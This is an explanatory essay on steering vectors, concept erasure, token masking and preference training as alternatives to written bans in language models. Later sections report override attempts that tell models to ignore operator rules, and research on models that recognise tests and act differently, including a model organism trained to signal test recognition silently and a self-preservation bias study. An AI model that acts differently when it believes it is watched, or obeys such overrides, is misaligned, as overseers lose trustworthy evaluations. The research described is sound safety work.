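The simplest method subtracts the average activations for texts without X from the average for texts with X. These texts can be very short. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the single prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracts the average over 100 unrelated nouns. Researchers usually take the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. Dividing the difference by its length gives a unit vector u, which keeps the direction but not the strength.

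*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tested vectors from different sources in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. How well a vector worked depended more on what the model was about to do at the point in the text where the vector was taken than on whether the target appeared there.

Researchers can also train a vector, keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting the vector until adding it makes the model likely to write example answers that contain X. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) train the vector on preferences between answers, using data that contain no prohibitions. To suppress a concept, they subtract the trained vector.

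Another source is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ measures how active that feature is. On any given text, nearly all the fᵢ are zero. Someone still has to find which feature corresponds to X, if any does. *SAIF* (2025) does this for instructions by running the same inputs with and without the instruction and ranking the features by how consistently the instruction activates them.

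### Three operations

The component of the activations h along a unit vector u is the number h·u. Steering can reduce it in three ways:

- Subtraction takes away a fixed amount: h′ = h − αu, where α sets the strength.
- Ablation removes the whole component: h′ = h − (h·u)u.
- Clamped ablation removes the component only if it is positive: h′ = h − max(0, h·u)u.

Two dimensions are enough to show how the operations differ, although real activations have thousands. Let α = 2 and u = (1, 0), so that the first number in each activation measures X and the second stands for everything else.

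| Activations h | Subtraction | Ablation | Clamped ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (0.2, 4) | (−1.8, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (−1, 4) | (−3, 4) | (0, 4) | (−1, 4) |

At (3, 4), X is strongly present. Subtraction leaves some of it behind, while plain ablation and clamping remove it completely. At (0.2, 4), X is barely present, but subtraction still takes away 2, leaving the component well below zero. At (−1, 4), the component is already negative. Subtraction makes it more negative, clamping leaves it unchanged, and plain ablation raises it to zero, which moves the activations slightly towards X.

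Subtracting past zero can have side effects, because a direction that makes some words more likely usually makes others less likely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes this in models that compute a separate contribution from each concept to each token's logit. Subtracting the whole contribution of a concept such as publishing would suppress words related to publishing, but it would also promote every word that the concept had made less likely. The method therefore subtracts only the positive contributions, which applies clamping to individual tokens instead of to the activations.

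The operations also affect log-odds differently. Suppose X is a single token whose logit is w·h for a fixed vector w, ignoring the rescaling that models apply just before this step. At the last layer, subtraction then changes the logit by −α(w·u) on every text, and ablation changes it by −(h·u)(w·u). If w·u = 1, subtraction lowers the logit by 2 in all three rows of the table. Ablation lowers it by 3 at (3, 4) and by 0.2 at (0.2, 4), and raises it by 1 at (−1, 4).

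Subtraction works like a ban of constant strength, without the priming caused by naming X in the prompt. Ablation removes more where X is more active, so it should have the largest effect where semantic pressure is high, which is also where written bans fail most often. But ablation only sets the component along X's direction to zero, so the model may still produce X if other directions also make it likely.

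Clamped ablation seems to combine the advantages, but researchers don't always use it for the final answers. Wu and colleagues clamp during training, but *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) notes that they add or subtract a fixed multiple of the vector when they use it. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes softer versions of clamping, which gradually remove more as the activations align more closely with the concept.

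### What LEACE guarantees

Setting the component to zero assumes that zero is the neutral value. If ordinary texts have an average component of 1.5 along u, ablation makes every text unusual in this respect. The model may also have information about X in other directions that correlate with u. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, deals with both problems. It starts from a sample of activations with labels for whether X is present, and edits them with a formula:

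r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P picks out the part of the rescaled activations that varies with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain ablation is the special case in which the average is zero and the activations need no rescaling.

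After the edit, texts with X and texts without it have exactly the same average activations, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations and always gives the same output. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average activations, so its average output is the same for both groups. With a convex loss, the usual kind for training such classifiers, the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average output, so always giving that output does at least as well. Among all edits that multiply the activations by a matrix, add a constant, and make the two groups' averages equal, LEACE changes the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance.

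In a test on short biographies, LEACE erased gender from the last layer of BERT. Linear classifiers could then identify gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

The guarantee is narrower than "perfect erasure" suggests. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking texts when the averages are equal. Suppose a score is always 0 for texts without X. For texts with X, it is 1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth. Both groups average 0, but a text with X outranks one without it 90 percent of the time. Equal averages over all texts also don't ensure equal averages within a subset, such as texts about universities. For a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE removes at most one direction after rescaling, so the model's later, nonlinear layers may be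 able to recover X from the rest.

LEACE makes X harder to detect in the activations but doesn't necessarily stop the model from saying it. If the prompt names X, attention in later layers can also reintroduce information about X from earlier positions. Concept scrubbing reduces this problem by applying LEACE at every layer, fitting each edit to activations already changed by the earlier edits. Its inventors tested it on parts of speech and called for experiments with much narrower concepts, like those most bans concern.

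### Vectors built from a ban

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) built steering vectors from the bans themselves and found that the vectors often pointed toward the banned concept.

The vectors for each word w come from 20 requests, mostly unrelated to the word, each run with and without an added instruction. The vector at a given layer is the average difference in last-token activations between the two runs, scaled to length 1. An instruction such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer" gives an exclusion vector, and "Please include the word w in your response" gives an inclusion vector.

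To see what the exclusion vectors would do, the researchers converted them into logits, much as the logit lens does. These are some of the results from Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model:

| Banned word | Tokens that the exclusion vector favours |
|---|---|
| books | "books", "Books", "book" |
| congress | "Congress", "parlament", "Legisl" |
| fish | "fish", "aqu", "marine" |
| urbanization | "urban", "urb", "rural" |
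| adult | "youth", "Child", "Children" |
| hypothesis | "instead", "invece" (Italian for "instead") |

In seven of the nine examples that Stolfo and colleagues list, the exclusion vector favours the banned word or a fragment of it. They concluded that adding these vectors made the banned words more likely, so they built inclusion vectors and subtracted those instead. In validation tests, subtracting inclusion vectors kept the words out more often than adding exclusion vectors did, and produced less degenerate text at the same accuracy.

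The main test used 203 prompts from IFEval, 86 that required a word and 117 that banned one. It covered two instruction-tuned models, Phi-3 Mini and Google's Gemma 2 2B. For the bans, the researchers subtracted the inclusion vector at every token position in a single layer, layer 28 in Phi-3 Mini and layer 22 in Gemma. They had chosen the layer and strength beforehand on separate questions, each paired with a word that was likely to appear in the answer. Subtraction significantly reduced how often the models used the banned word, both when the prompt contained the written ban and when it did not. (The paper plots these accuracies as bars and doesn't state them in the text.)

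In one prompt, the user asks for the steps for documenting something in SAP, a business software package, and adds "Do not use the word step." The model breaks this rule without steering by writing "By following these steps", but with steering it writes "By following this comprehensive guide". The user's question also contains "steps", so removing the instruction would not have kept the word out of the context.

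A vector built from a ban can promote the banned word because of what it compares. One prompt contains the ban and the other has no instruction at all, so the difference includes the effect of the mention as well as the effect of the prohibition. Here is an invented example, in which the first number stands for w and the second for whether the answer should contain it:

| Vector | w | Wanted in the answer |
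|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 3 | 1 |
| Exclusion | 3 | −1 |
| Inclusion, subtracted | −3 | −1 |
| Exclusion minus inclusion | 0 | −2 |

Adding the exclusion vector adds much of w, along with a "not" that may be too weak to cancel it. Subtracting the inclusion vector counters both the mention of w and the instruction to include it. Subtracting the inclusion vector from the exclusion vector would cancel the mention they share and leave only the prohibition, but Stolfo and colleagues report no test of this contrast.

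When a prompt bans w, the model's activations at the end of the prompt often differ from those for the plain request mainly by the presence of w. This fits the suppression account of negation, in which the concept becomes active and the model then has to suppress it. The two exceptions look more like construction. "Adult" has natural opposites, and its vector favours "youth" and "children", though "books" has no natural opposites.

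This doesn't show that a written ban makes w more likely. A ban stays in the context, so attention can use it at every later step, while the vector carries over only an average taken at one position. Converting the vector into logits also skips the remaining layers, which may lower w's logit again. The validation tests show that subtracting inclusion vectors works better than adding exclusion vectors, but they don't show that adding exclusion vectors is worse than doing nothing.

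Nobody appears to have repeated the exclusion experiment. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) uses 86 word-inclusion prompts from IFEval but lists none for exclusion. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reuses the scoring for formatting instructions.

Research on "do not think about X" instructions offers a partial check. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model that processes both images and text had to write a fixed sentence about a photo while either imagining some other object or not thinking about it. Both instructions name the object, but its direction was more active under "imagine" for 95 to 99 percent of concepts across a range of later layers, so the model evidently processes the two instructions differently. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) cites a broader study by Kowalski and colleagues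 with a stronger result. In almost all of their models, a concept the model was told not to think about while copying a sentence was no easier to detect than if the prompt had never mentioned it. Anthropic's experiments had found it slightly easier to detect.

These studies measured activations while the model was writing something else, whereas Stolfo and colleagues measured them at the end of the prompt. The results are compatible if the representation of a banned word is active just after the model processes the ban and fades as the model writes.

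### Where the name appears

Stolfo and colleagues name the forbidden concept, w, in 20 prompts to build each vector. The model then answers in a separate run, and its context doesn't include the name unless the user or the operator adds it. Only the vector carries over, so attention can't retrieve the name from the earlier prompts.

However, if Stolfo and colleagues are right about the exclusion vectors, adding one makes w more likely even when the prompt never contained w. Keeping w out of the context therefore doesn't rule out priming by the vector itself, and the vector's sign and source matter too.

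*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) builds a vector without showing the model the concept's name, using guessing-game prompts. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", one prompt asks it to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account" and the other uses "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues cancel out, so the average difference should reflect what distinguishes a bank from a treasury. A filter discards any list that contains either word or a variant of it. GPT-4o needed the names to write the clues, but the steered model never received them.

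The researchers added the resulting vectors to Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o score the sentence completions from 0 (no shift towards the target word) to 2 (a clear shift). Sentences that already called for the target word averaged 1.28, those that called for the source word averaged 0.66, and unrelated ones averaged 0.18. The 0.66 average is the most relevant to bans, and it means the model moved away from words like "treasury" only part of the time or only partly.

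For comparison, they built vectors directly from the words' input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. These scored only 0.43 on sentences that called for the target. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they added these first-layer vectors at layer 11, but it suggests that a word's input embedding is not a particularly good source for its concept direction.

Leaving the concept's name out of a written ban achieves less. Ramnauth and Scassellati also tested bans that described the concept without naming it, such as "large mammal living in arctic regions" for a white bear. Their classifiers still detected the concept more easily than when the prompt didn't refer to it at all, by up to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. The description presumably activates the concept in the model as the clues do in the guessing game, but in the context from which the model answers.

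### Costs

Steering requires access to the model's activations. People who run an open model have this access, but operators who use a commercial model through its provider's API can usually send only text.

Each concept also needs its own vector, and a vector generally works only in the model that produced it or a closely related one. Building one is easy, since it takes only 20 examples per word, but using many at once is harder. Stolfo and colleagues successfully combined a word ban with an instruction to write in lowercase, but they applied the two vectors at different layers because earlier researchers had mostly failed to merge vectors for different behaviours into one. A ban as broad as the one in Codex, which covers animals in general, would need many vectors.

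Vectors for related words are easier to combine. Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors for several words, such as "treasury", "lender" and "brokerage", and found that the average also steered the model away from related words they had not included, such as "mortgage". This spillover would help an operator who wants to ban a whole topic, but it would be a problem for someone who wants to exclude Stanford and still discuss Harvard.

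Steering can also make the text worse. For word instructions, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o answer about five yes-or-no questions about the quality of each response. Steering lowered the share of positive answers by at most about 0.03. Stronger subtraction kept out more banned words but gradually reduced quality. In their experiments with format instructions, some responses became repetitive, and one listed Kentucky among the thirteen original American colonies. Wang and colleagues measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. On unrelated sentences, their clue-based vectors raised perplexity by 0.08, and the vectors built from input embeddings raised it by 1.42.

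These averages may hide failures in individual cases. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found steering had the opposite of its intended effect on a substantial minority of inputs. They attributed this to accidental correlations in the texts used to compute the vector, or to a direction that separated those texts poorly. Steering can therefore backfire, as a written ban can, and measuring this requires the same comparison with the base rate.

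Subtraction can also cause problems when the user asks about X. A chatbot that should not discuss Stanford still has to recognise a question about Stanford to decline it politely or suggest a British university. A written ban leaves that ability intact. Stolfo and colleagues subtract their vectors at every token position, including those in the user's question, which may make it harder for the model to tell what the question is about. They didn't test this directly.

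Concept scrubbing can do serious harm when a model depends on the concept. After LEACE removed part-of-speech information from every layer, the prediction error of Meta's LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no effect. In Pythia 12B, another open model, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their frequency alone. Models need parts of speech for almost every word they write but rarely need the concept of Stanford, so removing it should do far less harm overall, mostly on questions about Stanford.

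One possible compromise is to steer only while the model writes its answer. This would leave its activations at the question unchanged, but attention could still carry information about Stanford from those activations into the answer.

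## Steering compared with a written ban

An operator has little reason to replace a written ban with a steering vector unless the vector works at least as well and does acceptably little harm to the rest of the answer. To compare them, researchers have to apply both methods to the same model and the same concepts. They also need to measure how often the model mentions each concept without either method, since any method looks successful with a concept that the model would hardly have mentioned anyway. And they have to score answers for quality as well as avoidance, because a vector strong enough to turn the text into gibberish also keeps out the forbidden concept.

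Ideally, the experiment would also include a ban on something unrelated and a random vector of the same length, because any change to the prompt or the activations may affect how often X appears. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, for example, the concept appeared in 10.0 percent of answers without a ban and 12.3 percent with a ban on something else.

### One vector for adding and suppressing

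Wu and colleagues compared steering vectors with written bans, using concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees". For each concept they had 72 instructions, each with an ordinary answer y and an answer y_X that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept.

Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), trains one vector on these pairs for use in both directions. When the vector is added, y_X should become the more likely answer. Under clamped ablation along the same vector, y should:

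Δ₊ = β₊·ℓ(y_X | vector added) − ℓ(y | vector added)

Δ₋ = β₋·ℓ(y | vector ablated) − ℓ(y_X | vector ablated)

loss = −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋)

Here ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token. The weights β₊ and β₋ are at least 1 and grow when the unsteered model gives the preferred answer a much lower probability than the other. The loss is low only when both differences are large. "Reference-free" means that training doesn't keep the model close to its original behaviour. Wu and colleagues left out this constraint because steering often requires answers that are very unlikely under the original model, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

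To suppress a concept, they subtracted a multiple of the trained vector. They also tested a vector from ordinary training, which only makes y_X more likely. For the written ban, GPT-4o mini wrote a system prompt for each concept that told the model to avoid any related content.

A judge model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for avoiding the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The suppression score is their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is zero if any mark is zero. Some invented answers illustrate this:

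| Answer | Avoidance | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer full of X | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fluent answer to some other question | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No X, but clumsy and partly off the point | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Good answer with some X | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The written ban had the highest score in every model. For the two Gemma-2 models, the table gives the better of the two layers that Wu and colleagues tried:

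| Model | Written ban | Vector, ordinary training | Vector, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

RePS helped only in the two larger models, and on Gemma-2-9B ordinary training did slightly better. The choice of layer mattered more. On Gemma-2-9B, the RePS vector scored 1.100 at layer 20 and 0.834 at layer 31. Each layer was tested on a different list of concepts, but the written ban scored almost the same on both lists (1.447 and 1.431), so the concepts are unlikely to explain the difference.

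The ban's lead over RePS shrinks from 0.347 on Gemma-2-9B to 0.227 on Gemma-3-27B. Model size may not be the cause, because the Gemma-3 models also had fewer concepts (100 instead of 500 per list) and could write longer answers.

The comparison has no score for the models without a ban or a vector. They would probably have mentioned the concept often, because Wu and colleagues had rewritten the users' requests to draw it out. The comparison therefore tests suppression when the request strongly pushes the model toward the concept. The rewritten requests also put the concept in the context of the steered models. If a request already brings up apple trees, a ban that names them again probably adds little priming, so the test can't show how much an operator gains by avoiding the name.

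Combined scores also don't show whether the vectors did worse because they left more of the concept in the answers or because they damaged the answers while removing it.

### When the user tells the model to ignore the ban

The result reversed when users told the model to disregard its instructions. For this test, Wu and colleagues used 20 rules that a program can check, such as whether an answer includes a telephone number. They placed the ban either before or after the user's message.

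| Method | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ban before the message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Ban after the message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector, ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Wu and colleagues observe that models that follow instructions better are also easier to persuade to abandon earlier ones. A steering vector isn't part of the text, so the user has no written instruction to argue against.

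In another test, the prompt contained many examples of answers that broke the rule. On Gemma-3-12B, the steering vector did much better than a ban placed before these examples and about as well as a ban placed after them. This setup resembles long conversations in which a model's own lapses encourage more lapses, and where restating the rule should help. But when the ban came at the end, the models tended to reveal it to the user.

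A ban can fail without priming if the model gives the user's latest request more weight than the operator's rule. Developers can train models to give that request less weight. The steering vector's advantage might be much smaller with a model like GPT-5.4, which nearly always followed the operator's rules in *IH-Benchmark*.

A vector is also harder to override when the user has a good reason. Codex's ban on goblins and other creatures allowed them when they were relevant to the request. A fixed vector would still suppress mentions of pigeons for someone writing software to track them.

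### Adding a concept and removing one

Steering papers often test only whether a vector can add a concept. In the experiments in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, a recent example that uses AxBench, suppression appears only when users ask the model to leave out a concept that the vector is adding.

A method's success at adding a concept doesn't reliably predict its success at suppressing one. On Gemma-2-2B, the RePS vector scored 0.756 at adding concepts, compared with 0.698 for a written instruction. But when Wu and colleagues tested suppression with vectors trained the same way, the written ban scored higher, at 1.397 to 1.205. A plausible reason is that a single direction leading to a concept is enough to add it, while suppression requires blocking all such directions.

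*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* also measured the effect of steering on unrelated tasks. The table shows accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems while the model was under instruction, or under steering, to bring in some concept:

| Condition | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Written instruction | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Vector at every token | 4.2% | 6.9% |
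| Vector at four prompt tokens | 66.8% | 79.2% |

Both vectors come from preference training. The one applied at every token almost eliminated the model's ability to solve these problems, and limiting the vector to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt preserved much more of that ability. This restriction is the opposite of steering only while the model writes, and the result suggests that constant interference with the answer causes much of the loss.

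These drawbacks arise when steering adds a concept, and suppressing one may need only a weaker vector. But subtracting a fixed vector moves the activations as far as adding it does, even when the text is unrelated to the concept.

Reducing the steering strength when X is absent avoids some of the damage. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) does this with classifiers that detect the concept in the activations, and steers only in layers where the classifier is more than 75 percent accurate. In one demonstration, which aimed to keep bananas out of the text, several standard methods drastically changed how the model continued a neutral sentence about a man with many friends. With the classifiers, the continuation stayed close to the original even at twice the overall strength, and the method still suppressed mentions of bananas after a prompt about them. These are sample texts, so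 they don't show how often the method works.

### Masking and steering in Taboo

The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues has a base rate. Besides a ban that named the forbidden words and also covered any word with the same root, they tested two other ways to enforce the rules on their 194 Italian cards.

One was token masking, which sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the program can never choose them. Candussio and colleagues used two versions:

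- **Masking in advance** blocks every token that matches the beginning of a forbidden word's stem, or that begins with the stem. This excluded 469 tokens per card on average, from a vocabulary of 262,145. One card forbids the phrase "per la miseria", and because *per* and *la* are ordinary Italian words for "for" and "the", the program blocked 2,171 tokens.
- **Masking while writing** lets the model complete each word and then checks it. If the word is forbidden, the program goes back to its first token, blocks that token at that position and lets the model continue.

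The other method, steering with a sparse autoencoder, was tested only on gemma-3-4b-it. The steered model received the same prompt as in the condition without a ban, so its context never contained the list of forbidden words.

To measure quality, they had two models read each description and predict the word on the card. A guess counted as correct if the word's first token was among the judge's ten most likely tokens. These are the results for descriptions by gemma-3-4b-it:

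| Condition | Followed the rules | Used a forbidden word | Used only a related form | Guessed by Gemma | Guessed by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 52.1% | 12.3% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Named ban | 91.2% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Masking in advance | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Masking while writing | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Feature steering | 55.7% | 31.4% | 11.9% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

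The paper also reports 56.7 percent for steering. The extra percentage point apparently comes from descriptions that contained the target word, which break the rules of Taboo without using a forbidden word.

Steering raised compliance by about 22 percentage points over the base rate, and the written ban raised it by 57 points, despite naming all the forbidden words.

For Gemma, masking kept out every forbidden word, which the ban did not, and both judges found the masked descriptions easier to guess. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a ban leads a model to write overcautious descriptions that leave out too much, while masking forces it to paraphrase precisely.

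The results for gpt-oss-20b are less favourable to masking. With reasoning off, compliance was 72.2 percent under the ban and 82.5 percent with masking in advance. With reasoning on, it was 97.4 percent under the ban and 92.3 percent with masking. Most failures with masking occurred because the model wrote the target word, which the prompt had not explicitly ruled out. Without reasoning, this happened in 17.5 percent of masked descriptions, compared with 12.9 percent of those with no ban and 3.1 percent of those under the ban. Blocking the most obvious clues may have left the target word as the next most likely word.

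Masking is also narrower than a written ban because it works on strings of characters. An operator can mask "Stanford" but would need a long list to mask the names of American universities, and the model could still describe Stanford without naming it. Masking can't make a blocked word more likely, though, because the probability of a blocked token is always zero.

### How good the steered descriptions were

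Gemma guessed the target from 21.1 percent of the steered descriptions, nearly twice the rate for descriptions written under the ban. Candussio and colleagues conclude that steering preserves the associations a good description needs. But about 43 percent of the steered descriptions contained a forbidden word or a related form, and the makers of Taboo forbid those words because they give the answer away. Descriptions written without a ban contained the most forbidden words, and both judges guessed the target from them most often. A fairer comparison would use only descriptions that followed the rules.

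The two judges also disagree about masking. Gemma guessed more from the steered descriptions than from the masked ones, and gpt-oss guessed fewer.

Human readers guessed 38.10 percent of the targets from masked descriptions, 31.03 percent from steered ones and 23.44 percent from those written under the ban. These percentages match 24 of 63, 9 of 29 and 15 of 64 guesses, too few to rank steering against the ban. Only Gemma wrote steered descriptions, so differences between models could also affect the comparison. All the models did poorly compared with careful human writers, whose descriptions let other people guess 85 percent of the targets.

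More seriously, 44.83 percent of the steered descriptions in the human test switched from Italian to another language, usually English, French or Spanish, compared with 6.35 percent of the masked descriptions and none of those written under the ban. An English description can easily express a concept without using the Italian word for it. Some of the steered model's compliance may therefore come from the change of language, so even 55.7 percent may overstate how well steering suppressed the concepts.

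### One feature per word

Other choices in the experiment probably made steering look worse than it could be. For each forbidden word, Candussio and colleagues ran the model on the Italian sentence for "The forbidden word is …" and picked the feature most active on that word at layer 29 of 34. They then averaged the directions of these features and subtracted the average from the activations h at every step, in proportion to their length:

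h′ = h − α·|h|·(d₁ + … + d_k)/k

The averaging weakens the effect on each word. If the directions for five words have nothing in common, each contributes only a fifth of its strength. Anything they share survives in full. Write each direction as dᵢ = s + uᵢ, where s is the shared part and uᵢ is specific to the word. The average is then

s + (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅)/5

All the words are Italian, so s may represent Italian itself. Subtracting it would push the model towards other languages, which would explain the switching. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simple test would be to apply each direction separately, or to remove the shared part first.

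The most active feature may also be the wrong one to steer. Candussio and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can respond reliably to a word and still have little influence on whether the model writes it. Scores for adding concepts to Gemma-2-9B suggest how much the choice of features matters. Wu and colleagues list 0.191 for steering with autoencoder features, while *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* lists 0.546 for a later method that selects them more carefully.

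Layer 29 may also be too late for steering. In Wu and colleagues' tests, steering vectors worked better near the middle of Gemma-2-9B than about three quarters of the way through. But this doesn't hold for every model, since Stolfo and colleagues kept words out of Phi-3 Mini's output by steering at layer 28 of 32.

The 55.7 percent result therefore reflects this version of steering more than steering in general. But Wu and colleagues trained a separate vector for each concept and searched for good settings, and their vectors still did worse than a written ban when users didn't try to override the ban.

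### Telling a model that it is not being tested

Safety researchers face a similar choice when a model recognises that it is being tested. This recognition may change the model's behaviour and make the test less informative. They can steer against the model's representation of being tested, or they can write "this is not an evaluation", which names the idea they want to suppress.

Steering can greatly reduce how often models mention being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained a classifier on passages in which a model's reasoning did or didn't refer to a test. They then edited the 800 sets of feed-forward weights that best matched the classifier's direction, so this is a permanent change to the model instead of a change to its activations. They tested the edit on harmful requests that they had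 not used to train the classifier. Some named plausible websites or organisations, and others named clearly fictitious ones. The edit had the following effect:

| Model | Mentions of being tested, original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 17.7% | 0.81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.9% | 6.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.7% | 0.94% |

The edit also changed the models' behavior. On some tasks, Qwen3 carried out about twice as many harmful requests after the edit. That may be how the model behaves when it doesn't treat the task as a test, or the edit may have directly made it less likely to refuse.

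Random vectors can help rule out such general effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. This made the model worse at telling the two apart and slightly reduced its accuracy on other tasks. Random vectors of matching strength reproduced none of the steering effects on three related tasks.

Suppression is hard to demonstrate when models rarely mention tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had a judge score mentions of testing from 0 to 3. In each of six models, at least 93.9 percent of answers scored 0. Steering towards the idea of a test raised the average score, but steering away from it didn't consistently lower the score, because the average was already close to zero. The same difficulty arises in *Quantifying Self-Preservation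 Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), where words that suggest awareness of a test appeared in only 0.8 percent of one Nemotron model's answers. Steering against that awareness left the model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) directly compared steering with written statements. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about X100, a fictional series of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to use the sign without discussing tests in its reasoning. The sign then signalled that the model had recognised a test.

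In every condition, the system prompt identified the model as an X100. In two of them, it also described the conversation either as deployment, meaning ordinary use, or as not an evaluation. In the steered condition, the researchers instead added a vector that pointed from tests towards ordinary use, at six layers. They had built it from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The table shows how often the sign appeared:

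| Material | No statement | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

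The statement that named evaluation and denied it nearly eliminated the sign. The statement that avoided the word hardly helped on the first three tests, and steering fell in between. If naming a concept usually did more harm than the negation did good, the statement that avoided the word should have worked better than the one that used it.

The two statements differ in more than the name, however. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model can be in deployment and still be under evaluation, so the evidence in a multiple-choice question contradicts "not an evaluation" but not "deployment."

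The training also favoured written statements over steering. It taught the model a rule about when to use the sign, and some examples included a system prompt that explicitly called the conversation an evaluation, so the model could learn to rely on such statements. The steering vector came from the original model, which had not been trained on the rule. Also, a model that leaves out the sign because the prompt says the conversation is not a test may still represent it as a test.

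The sign also isn't the forbidden concept itself. Testing whether the denial backfires would require counting how often the model mentions tests in its reasoning or answers, with and without the statement "this is not an evaluation". Donnelly and colleagues counted such mentions in the reasoning for prompts with no statement and for prompts describing the conversation as an evaluation, but they did not count them for prompts with the denial.

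## Preference training to obey a ban or to avoid a concept

Steering requires applying a vector every time the model answers, while training changes the model itself, so operators can then use it through text alone. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers can use it to teach a model to obey an operator's ban on any named concept, or to avoid one particular concept even when nobody has banned it.

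Preference training can aim to make a model obey bans in general, which means lowering P₁, the probability of X under a ban, for every X while leaving the base rate P₀ unchanged. It can also aim to make the model avoid a single concept X, which means lowering P₀ for that X. Only the second approach keeps the name of X out of the context. If bans failed mainly because they name X, training a model to obey them shouldn't help much, since the prompt still contains the name.

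### Pairs made by revision

Castricato and colleagues pursued the first aim and generated their training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 suggested 200 everyday topics and then about 2,500 pairs of alternatives or competitors, such as Nike and Adidas. The researchers checked both lists by hand.
2. An open model, StableBeluga2-70B, planned and wrote conversations that start from one member of a pair and lead naturally to the chatbot mentioning the other.
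3. The same model criticised the chatbot's last reply, then rewrote it to leave out the forbidden entity and return to the permitted one.
4. Filters discarded conversations in which the chatbot mentioned the forbidden entity too early, never mentioned it, or still mentioned it after the revision.

This left 162,000 conversations in 29 domains. (If the model still had its plan for the conversation in the context during step 3, it tended to leave the forbidden entity in, so the researchers removed the plan. That looks like priming, but the plan also called for the mention.)

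Castricato and colleagues call the method Direct Principle Feedback. It shortens Constitutional AI, an earlier procedure in which a model revises its answers according to written principles, trains on the revisions, and then learns from a ranking of further answers. They skip the ranking and use the original reply as the rejected answer and its revision as the preferred one. This gives them more control over how the two answers differ than using two independent replies would.

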